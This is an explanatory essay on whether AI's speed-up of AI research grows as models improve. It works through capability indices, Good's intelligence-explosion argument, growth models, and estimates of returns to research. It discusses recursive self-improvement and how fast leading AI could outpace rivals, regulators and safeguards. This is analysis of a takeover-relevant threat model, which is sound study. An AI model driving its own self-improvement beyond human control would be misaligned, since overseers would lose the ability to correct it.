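# Does AI's speed-up of AI research grow as AI improves? Why the answer decides whether an intelligence explosion follows

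## What does it mean for AI to speed up AI research?

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do a growing share, especially at the companies that build the most advanced models, so each new model helps build the next. If that help stays the same size, AI progress is faster than before but otherwise unchanged. If the help grows as the systems improve, progress could keep accelerating. In the extreme case, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, AI could far surpass human ability within months or a few years.

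The help AI gives researchers looks fairly mundane. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on the subject with people from AI companies, government and academia. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) records one machine learning researcher's remark that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. AI can speed up research long before full automation, the point at which it can do all the work of AI research without people.

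### Where AI progress comes from

A developer who wants a better model can use more computing power to train it or improve the software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives GPT-3 as an example of progress through computing power. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. Software covers nearly everything besides computing power, including the network's structure, the training method, the choice of data and the programs that let a finished model use tools.

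Improvement in AI software is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute (computing power used for training) a developer needs to reach a given capability. When efficiency doubles, the same capability takes half the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given capability had been falling about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall at all to fiftyfold. Forethought settled on a doubling of efficiency about every six months, or fourfold a year.

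Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles both has four times the effective compute. This measure is partly a convention, because some software advances give a model new abilities rather than just reducing the compute needed for existing ones, and these are hard to express as compute savings. Forethought's example is training on human feedback, which fits a text predictor for particular roles.

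People, and now AI systems, improve algorithms by having ideas and testing them. Toner and colleagues divide the work roughly between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power, and research engineers, who write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and assemble data. The tests also need chips. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a team without chips cannot tell its good ideas from its bad ones, and that chips are of little use to a company with no ideas to test. "Research effort" here means the combined quantity of human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments. A compute bottleneck occurs when a shortage of chips, for either experiments or training, holds progress back however much labour is available.

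The returns to research are the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from a one per cent increase in all the research effort to date. If the returns are two, one per cent more total effort yields two per cent more efficiency. Even then, each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before, because it requires the same percentage increase in a larger total. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

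### What a capability index measures

Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum, and scores at either extreme cannot show which of two models is better. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks.

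The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests. A statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, and WeirdML, which has a shallower slope. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

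The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Only differences between models' scores and changes in how fast the leading score rises are meaningful.

The index behaves like a logarithmic scale of training compute. Each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points, whether the developer starts small or large. Ho and colleagues found this pattern when they compared their capability scores with training compute, which the fitting procedure does not use. On the scale in their paper, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their central estimate is that a doubling adds about 0.12 units. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so a year of progress was worth nearly five doublings, or about a 26-fold increase in effective compute.

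At twice the historical rate, progress that used to take a year takes six months. Models gain twice as many points a year, and effective compute grows about 700-fold a year, because the 26-fold growth that used to take a year now happens twice. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning that models become twice as capable, or that effective compute grows 52-fold a year instead of 26-fold.

The historical rate, meaning the pace of capability growth before AI contributed much to AI research, was not constant. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). The leading score rose by 0.35 units a year before the break and by 0.69 after it, so a company moving at twice the later pace is moving at almost four times the earlier one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration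 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at roughly double its former pace. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI), that former pace was measured from March 2024 to October 2025, which is the faster period and so the more demanding baseline.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied on Anthropic's internal version of the index, the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores do not match the public ones.

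Both versions reduce many abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues' model overpredicted how well several Claude models would do on an image-based benchmark and underpredicted how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 would do on a coding one. Developers can also tune a model to the tests. The spacing of the scale depends on the shape of the curve the statisticians assume, which matters a good deal when looking for an acceleration. Ho and colleagues' acceleration detector raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time, on average, when they ran it on simulated histories with no acceleration. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

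### Why researchers must speed up more than progress does

If an AI company's staff start working five times faster, its AI progress will speed up by much less than five times because of the steps between their labour and a finished model.

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work that research staff get done. It is hard to infer from measures of activity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares an uplift of ten to being in a bubble where researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Employing ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because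 people in large teams duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

Turning labour into better algorithms requires experiments, and a team's supply of chips limits how many it can run. If AI lets a team think of and code four times as many ideas but the team has no more chips to test them on, it will discover improvements less than four times as fast. Under Cotra's simple assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, it will discover them twice as fast.

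Better algorithms are in turn only one part of effective compute. Suppliers and budgets limit how fast the company can add training chips, and faster coding doesn't change that. In Ho and colleagues' central figures, algorithms supplied about 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year, and compute supplied the other 0.25. To double the total to 1.10 while compute still supplies 0.25, algorithms would have to supply 0.85, nearly three times their old contribution. Cotra gets a similar figure of two and a half to three times.

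The final result is the progress speed-up, the factor by which AI makes overall capability growth faster than its historical rate. Because each step passes on only part of the gain from the one before, a progress speed-up of two needs a labour uplift well above two, which Cotra puts at four to nine. The exact figure depends on how far labour can substitute for experiments, which researchers dispute, but it exceeds two in any case as long as the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

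Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If the labour uplift jumped to five and stayed there, progress would speed up at first, then slow as the remaining ideas got harder. The uplift has to keep rising just to hold the progress speed-up at two. Reports of a growing labour uplift therefore don't show that the progress speed-up is growing.

### Good's argument, and three claims inside it

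The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than any of these measurements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo reprints the sentence with that proviso, which many later quotations leave out. Good's guess that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better than his forecast that it would exist by 2000.

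Good's argument leaves out how much better each machine is than the one that designed it, and how long the design takes. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated the argument in explicit steps. The last step, from AI above human level to AI far above it, rests on the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also described how this could fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent above the starting point.

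The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the support for the assumption is weak. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's critique notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that nobody would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This shows how much input a gain in intelligence can require. It is less direct evidence of how much a gain in intelligence adds to the ability to design AI, which Good's argument depends on. "Proportionate" also has no clear meaning when intelligence is measured on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Partly for that reason, recent models of the feedback loop often use algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which have units, instead of intelligence.

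People who discuss the subject today often run together three claims that Good's argument also leaves joined.

One claim is that AI speeds up AI research, which requires only a progress speed-up above one. Some observers at the Georgetown workshop compared AI tools to modern programming languages, which also made researchers faster without setting off an intelligence explosion. Permanently doubling the pace would fit ten years of progress into five. That would be a very large change for the world, but the pace would still be steady.

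Another claim is that the speed-up grows as AI improves, because a better model helps research more than its predecessor did. Growth of this kind isn't enough for an explosion either. Each increase may be smaller than the last, as in Chalmers' series, or the increases may continue only while companies keep adding chips and staff.

The most important claim is that the speed-up grows fast enough to sustain itself. A more capable model speeds up later progress, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. Feedback strength measures how much a capability gain speeds up later progress, relative to how much harder progress becomes. If it is above one, growth keeps getting faster even if human staff and computing power stop growing, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that lasts long enough to carry capability far beyond human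 level in months or a few years.

AI can speed up AI research without its capability ever becoming infinite, although capability does become infinite in some mathematical models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects the real process to go that far. It also highlights the generation time, which is the time from an improvement in AI to its use in building the next improvement. If a new model takes months to train, a cycle of improvement cannot be completed in days, however capable the model is.

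The main question is whether the speed-up grows fast enough to sustain itself, and evidence for the weaker claims does not settle it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the belief that full automation will come soon from the belief that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. In Davidson's account, the second belief depends mainly on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate over time with computing power held fixed. Somebody could expect full automation next year and still think the gains would fade. Most participants at the Georgetown workshop expected companies to use AI more and more in their research, but they had no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau.

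## Why does it matter whether the speed-up grows as AI improves?

Two AI companies could both progress at twice the historical rate today and be far apart a year later, if the speed-up stays at two at one company but grows as the models improve at the other. If the historical rate is 15 points a year on a capability index, the gap could be one point after three months and 47 points after a year. At the historical rate, 47 points would take more than three years.

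How soon AI will reach some distant level of capability therefore depends much more on how the speed-up changes along the way than on its size today.

### A worked example

Suppose the best models have historically gained 15 points a year on a capability index, and the progress speed-up is now 2. Both numbers are realistic. Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and METR estimated a speed-up of roughly 2 at Anthropic.

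Claude Fable 5 scores 32 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two years earlier, in June 2024. It scores about 63 points higher than LLaMA-13B, a small model that Meta released in early 2023. A gain of 120 points would be larger than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a very weak chatbot from April 2023.

Let x be the number of points gained from now. The speed-up in the example depends on x, not on the date, because researchers get more help only once they have a better model. The speed-up could stay at 2. It could fade by about 1 per cent with each point, perhaps because the remaining ideas get harder faster than AI gets more helpful. It could rise linearly, by 0.06 with each point. Or it could rise exponentially, by about 3 per cent with each point, doubling every 23 points. These are assumptions about the net speed-up, after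 allowing for harder ideas, and none of them comes from data.

To find how long a gain takes, add up the time needed for each point. At the historical rate, a point takes a fifteenth of a year, or 24 days. At a speed-up of 2 it takes 12 days, and at a speed-up of 4 it takes six. When the speed-up S(x) changes continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The number of years needed to gain G points is

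T(G) = ∫₀ᴳ dx / (15 × S(x))

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the same kind of integral to work out when a growing quantity reaches a given level, and whether it reaches every level by some fixed date. The results for the example are below.

| Speed-up | Value after x points | Years to gain G points | 30 points | 60 points | 120 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | G/15 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
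| Constant | 2 | G/30 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fading | 2e^(−0.01x) | (10/3) × (e^(0.01G) − 1) | 1.17 | 2.74 | 7.73 |
| Rising in a straight line | 2 + 0.06x | (10/9) × ln(1 + 0.03G) | 0.71 | 1.14 | 1.70 |
| Rising exponentially | 2e^(0.03x) | (10/9) × (1 − e^(−0.03G)) | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.08 |

The four cases that start at 2 take between 8 and 14 months to gain the first 30 points, and between 13 months and almost 8 years to gain 120.

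The fading case ends up barely better than having no speed-up at all. After 69 points progress is back at its historical rate, and after 120 it runs at 0.6 times that rate. AI is still helping at that point, but staff, chips and AI together no longer make up for how hard the remaining ideas have become. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen, in which AI helps mostly with problems that have limited room for improvement. Its example is the efficiency of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on chips. If kernels already run at 50 per cent of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double it, and any further help has to come from somewhere else.

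When the speed-up rises in a straight line with capability, it grows exponentially over time, because a faster pace brings the next increase sooner. In the example, it doubles about every nine months and reaches 9.2 after a gain of 120 points. Larger gains still take longer, and capability never becomes infinite by a particular date. A gain of 1,000 points would take 3.8 years.

The exponential case does have such a date. The first 30 points take eight months, the next 30 take about three months, and the 60 after that take eight weeks. Each point takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before, so the times add up to a finite total of 1/(30 × 0.03), or 1.11 years, and no finite gain takes longer. The formula would fail well before then, since it implies that after 120 points models gain 15 points every five days, which is less time than it takes to train a frontier model. But if it holds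 for just the first 60 points, progress that would take two years at the constant speed-up takes eleven months.

A mathematical model can easily obscure the difference between the straight-line and exponential cases. The index behaves like the logarithm of effective compute, so even a constant speed-up means exponential growth in effective compute, and both rising cases mean faster growth than that. Many recent models assume that the rate of progress is proportional to some fixed power of capability. In such a model, anything that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity on a definite date, as in the exponential case here. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this follows from the choice of formula. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would outgrow any exponential without ever reaching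 infinity. Accelerating growth is therefore weaker evidence for the most extreme outcome than those models suggest, although the straight-line case would still be fast enough to worry about.

### Why the paths look alike at first

Turning the formulas around gives the number of points gained after a given time.

| Speed-up | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
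| Constant | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Fading | 7.2 | 14.0 | 20.3 | 26.2 |
| Rising in a straight line | 8.4 | 18.9 | 32.1 | 48.7 |
| Rising exponentially | 8.5 | 19.9 | 37.5 | 76.8 |

After three months, the constant and exponential cases are one point apart. Researchers can't measure capability that precisely. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, runs from 158.9 to 164.7, or about three points either side of the estimate. After six months the gap is 4.9 points, which is large enough to notice, but one or two lucky releases could also explain it.

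Releases are also uneven. The leading public score rose by only 0.3 points between August 7 and October 7, 2025, and then by 4.8 points in the next nine weeks. An observer could have thought in October that progress had stalled and in December that it was taking off. A company that tests its own unreleased models has more data points than the public, but those models also improve in jumps.

Estimating the speed-up directly doesn't solve the problem. In the exponential case, the speed-up goes from 2 to 2.6 in three months and to 3.6 in six. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks. Both 2 and 2.6 fall within that range, so we could not use an estimate this uncertain to distinguish a constant speed-up from one that had been rising exponentially for three months.

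Better measurements would help, but they wouldn't settle what happens later, because the integral depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has reached yet. A speed-up that has risen exponentially for 30 points could level off at the 31st, and a flat one could start to rise if AI learned to do some part of research that had been slowing down the rest. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Still, if the speed-up has grown with each of the last several models, that is evidence that it will grow with the next one, though the evidence gets weaker for models further in the future.

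World population shows that a real acceleration can stop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count five doublings between the year 0 and 2000, from about 200 million people to 6.4 billion. The doublings took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people with ideas about how to farm better. An observer in 1960 who fitted a curve to the first four doublings would have been right about the fifth but badly wrong about the sixth, because population growth has slowed since. Davidson and colleagues expect any acceleration to be one part of an S-shaped curve, which steepens and later flattens.

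Even a temporary acceleration would give others less time to respond. Suppose a rival company follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. With a constant speed-up of 2, the rival is always 7.5 points behind. In the exponential case, it is 8.5 points behind after three months and 39 after a year, though the delay is still three months. Cunningham and colleagues worry about such gaps between countries as well as companies. They also expect institutions to lag behind and developers to have less time to put safeguards in place. If a law takes a year to pass, the leader's AI improves by 30 points in that time on the constant path and by 77 on the exponential one.

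### Why a one-off boost fades

A constant speed-up may seem like the cautious assumption, but it already requires AI's help to keep growing, because ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of research. In a simple version, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort and falls as efficiency improves:

growth rate = constant × (effort)ᵃ / (efficiency)ᵇ

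The exponent a is below one if extra effort brings less than proportionate gains, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives an equation for how the pace itself changes:

percentage change in the growth rate = a × (growth of effort) − b × (growth of efficiency)

Progress holds steady when the two terms cancel out. It speeds up if effort grows faster than needed for this, and slows if efficiency has been growing too fast for effort to keep up.

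Suppose both exponents are 0.5 and a company's research effort triples every year as it adds staff and chips. The terms cancel if efficiency also triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling for both in their own rough calculation. Now suppose the company adopts an AI model that multiplies its research effort by four. The labour uplift would have to be more than four, because the model supplies no extra chips. After that, the multiplier stays at four while staff and chips keep growing as before.

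The square root of four is two, so the pace of algorithmic progress doubles immediately. But the company is now using up ideas twice as fast, while its effort still only triples each year. The speed-up therefore fades, even though the AI continues to multiply effort by four. Algorithmic progress runs at 1.41 times its old pace after one year, 1.20 times after two, and 1.11 times after three.

The company's algorithms still end up four times as efficient as they would have been without AI, which puts the company about 15 months ahead of its old path. Its lead then stays the same. Economists call this a level effect, in contrast to a growth effect.

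The effect on overall capability is even smaller. If algorithms account for a little over half of the gain on the index, as in Ho and colleagues' central figures, the progress speed-up in the example starts at about 1.5 and falls to 1.2 within a year.

To keep algorithmic progress at twice its old pace, the company's effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. Growth in staff and chips still triples effort each year, so AI's multiplier would also have to triple every year, from 4 at the start to 12 after one year and 36 after two. This is why Cotra thinks Anthropic may need a labour uplift of about ten after several months at the faster pace, rather than the four to nine that would have been enough at the start.

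Evidence that the effect of a research boost fades comes mainly from whole economies. Jones (1995) argued that historical data plainly contradicted growth models which predicted that a country could permanently raise its growth rate by permanently devoting more resources to research. According to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, which uses the kind of model that replaced them, long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, and a larger but constant effort does not keep growth high.

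A string of temporary boosts can look permanent, though. Jones (2002) found that each increase in the share of the workforce doing research raises growth for a while and leaves income at a higher level. That share kept rising for 50 to 100 years, and growth held steady above the rate the economy could sustain once the share stopped rising. Similarly, if each new AI model multiplied research effort by more than the last, the boosts could overlap and make progress look steadily faster until a few models in a row added little.

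The comparison with national economies has limits. The boost in the example fades in only a few years because research effort triples annually. In an economy where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, the fade could take decades. More importantly, the share of people who do research can't go above 100 per cent, but AI labour has no such limit. Better algorithms increase it directly by letting the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Research that improves the AI doing the research therefore produces further boosts, whereas a one-off boost fades because nothing renews it.

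### A large speed-up without an explosion

Full automation of AI research would probably bring a large boost, but progress might not keep accelerating afterwards. Davidson and colleagues treat the size of the initial speed-up and whether progress then accelerates as separate questions. The initial speed-up is how much faster AI-driven progress is at first than human-driven progress was just before it. They define progress as accelerating if each step of a given size, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last.

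Suppose full automation raises the speed-up from 2 to 10, where it stays. On the earlier index, which historically gains 15 points a year, models would then gain 30 points in two and a half months and 120 points in less than ten months. That is faster than the exponential case, which needs 13 months for 120 points and doesn't overtake until both have gained about 165. But every further 30 points would take as long as the first 30, so progress wouldn't be accelerating by Davidson and colleagues' definition.

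In the first year, a constant speed-up would be hard to tell apart from an intelligence explosion, and for some purposes the difference wouldn't matter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-driven progress into every year and bring many of the same dangers. The important difference is that people could plan for a constant speed-up. A government that learned to cope with 150 points a year would still be coping the year after, whereas in the exponential case, progress would be faster than it had prepared for within months.

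AI progress has already had a smaller step up of this kind, at the break in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that the break roughly coincided with companies putting more effort into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. The leading public ECI score then climbed in roughly a straight line until mid-2026. A new training method is not automated research, so this shows only that the pace can nearly double and then hold steady on the public index.

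Cunningham and colleagues say Good was wrong to conclude that an intelligence explosion must follow once machines can design better machines, because automated researchers would face harder and harder problems, just as human researchers do. Once people stop contributing and the supply of chips is fixed, progress fizzles out if feedback strength is below one and keeps accelerating if it is above one.

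An exactly constant speed-up would need a feedback strength of exactly one, which Cunningham and colleagues call a knife-edge. It would be a strange coincidence if AI research landed exactly there, but much less of one if it came close, and the speed-up would then look nearly constant over the range that people care about. If the speed-up started at 10 and changed by only 0.2 per cent with each point, after 120 points it would be 12.7 if rising and 7.9 if falling. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought that returns to software research were probably around the balance point, possibly a little above it. They put the chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50 per cent, leaving aside any human decision to slow down. On those odds, even a company that had fully automated its research would be about as likely to see its progress slow down as speed up, unless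 it could also get more or better chips.

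## How fast must the speed-up grow for progress to keep accelerating by itself?

Progress keeps accelerating by itself if each improvement in AI increases research effort by more than is needed to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. The increase needed depends on the returns to research. If the returns are one, research effort has to double every time algorithmic efficiency doubles to keep the pace steady. If the returns are two, effort has to rise by only 41 per cent, but if they are a half, it has to quadruple. These figures follow from the growth model that Jones published in 1995, which most recent work on intelligence explosions uses in some form.

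### The Jones model

Jones was writing about the productivity of whole economies. Applied to AI, the model gives the rate at which researchers improve algorithms:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the formula behind the earlier example of a one-off boost, with λ and β in place of a and b:

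growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) is below one when researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the effort. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call "fishing out". If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent unless effort increases. If β were zero, a team of fixed size could improve its algorithms by the same percentage every year.

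For the growth rate to hold steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each 1 per cent gain in efficiency requires β/λ per cent more effort. Equivalently, 1 per cent more effort supports λ/β per cent more efficiency. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) define the returns to research as this ratio, λ/β, in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their definition agrees with the one based on total effort to date as long as effort grows by a steady percentage each year, because the total then grows by the same percentage.

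In this model, a fixed team of people always makes slower progress over time if β is above zero, so keeping up the pace takes more researchers. A growing population has supplied them in the wider economy, but AI research could supply its own by producing AI systems that do research.

### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI has taken over all the work and the supply of chips no longer grows. If better algorithms halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. The amount of AI labour is then C × A, where C is the computing power available to run AI researchers. If labour is the only kind of effort that matters, we can put C × A in place of R:

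growth rate = δ × (C × A)^λ / A^β = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side. As efficiency rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Progress therefore keeps accelerating by itself only if λ/β, the returns to research, is greater than one.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 7 per cent faster, or about 7 per cent slower if the values are swapped. If the company in the earlier example automated everything, its growth would neither speed up nor slow down, because both exponents are 0.5.

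Progress keeps accelerating only if the number of papers needed to double AI efficiency grows by less than a factor of two each time. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, since each doubling takes more papers than the last.

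Progress can be fast for a while even below the boundary. If the returns are 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would improve 32-fold in about ten months before slowing further. Forethought thinks a 32-fold improvement is roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware together. With returns of three, the next three doublings after the first month would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

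Those times assume that λ is 1, meaning that no work is duplicated. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on λ minus β, so a lower λ would weaken the acceleration even if the returns were still three. With λ at 0.5, each doubling would take 79 per cent as long as the one before, compared with 63 per cent in Forethought's version.

The derivation counts AI researchers but ignores any gain in their intelligence. For this reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that helped more. A shortage of chips for experiments would instead slow progress.

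### When people still do part of the work

AI companies are not at full automation, so their research effort doesn't rise in step with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers partial automation:

returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The condition above comes from tracing the effects of a 1 per cent gain in efficiency. If that gain raises capability by c per cent, and each per cent of capability raises research effort by e per cent, then effort rises by e × c per cent, which makes growth λ × e × c per cent faster. But ideas also get harder to find, which makes growth β per cent slower. Growth speeds up overall if λ × e × c is larger than β, and dividing by β gives the condition.

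The capability index can use any scale, as long as it is used consistently. The middle factor is effort gained per unit of capability and the last is capability gained per unit of efficiency, so the units of capability cancel.

Cunningham and colleagues think the last factor is the best measured. They put it at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They estimated this from how models' scores rise with training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute. The middle factor is the hardest to measure, and their rough calculation for recent Claude models gives a product below one.

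If AI research is fully automated and labour is the only input that matters, effort rises by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, so the second and third factors multiply to one. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, those factors would multiply to a half, and the returns to research would have to exceed two for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

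"Capability" in this condition means capability at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might keep getting better at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without improving as fast at most other jobs. A company could then cross the threshold for AI research while AI's effect on the economy grew much more slowly.

### The same boundary in different notation

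Several authors have derived this threshold separately, and their symbols are easy to confuse. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder further progress becomes. An AI that produces many good ideas can still have a low reproduction number if most of them never get into its successor. When the reproduction number is above one, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next.

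If capability is measured as the logarithm of A, then under full automation the surviving gain is λ and the hardening is β. Burtsev's number is then λ/β, the same as the returns to research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead uses the exponent of A in the rate of discovery. After the substitution for AI labour, this exponent is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β.

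The table shows what each measure would be under full automation with fixed chips, if labour is the only bottleneck.

| Source | Measure | Formula | λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought | r, the returns to software research | λ/β | 2 | 0.5 |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | r, the exponent of A | 1 + λ − β | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Product of the three factors | λ/β | 2 | 0.5 |
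| Burtsev | Reproduction number | λ/β | 2 | 0.5 |

All four cross 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere, so an r of 1.3 in one paper can describe the same situation as an r of 2 in another. Burtsev uses r in a third sense, for the baseline speed of research, which in that model doesn't affect which side of the boundary the system is on.

The baseline speed doesn't affect the threshold because extra chips or staff only multiply the growth rate by a constant. In the formula for full automation, four times as many chips would make progress 2.3 times as fast if λ is 0.6, but would not change the exponent λ − β. A rich company could therefore improve its models very quickly and still be below the threshold, while a slower company could be above it.

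Companies also learn from one another, so Burtsev also counts gains that spread between them. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and an improvement at one also produces 0.4 of an improvement at the other. Equal gains at both then lead to gains 1.1 times as large in the next cycle, which puts the two together above the threshold, though each alone would be below it.

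### How large are the returns to research?

If research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought uses this ratio to estimate the returns for algorithms in general. The median algorithm for large problems improved by 28 per cent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, so the returns are about four. Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

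In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates returns of 1.07 for AI companies by comparing efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year with staff growth of about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), one for language models and one for image recognition. The older figures for other kinds of software come from researchers at Epoch AI.

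| Field | Central estimate | Range | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Frontier AI, rough calculation | 1 | none given | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Image recognition, 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Image recognition, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | none given | Forethought |
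| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | none given | Forethought |
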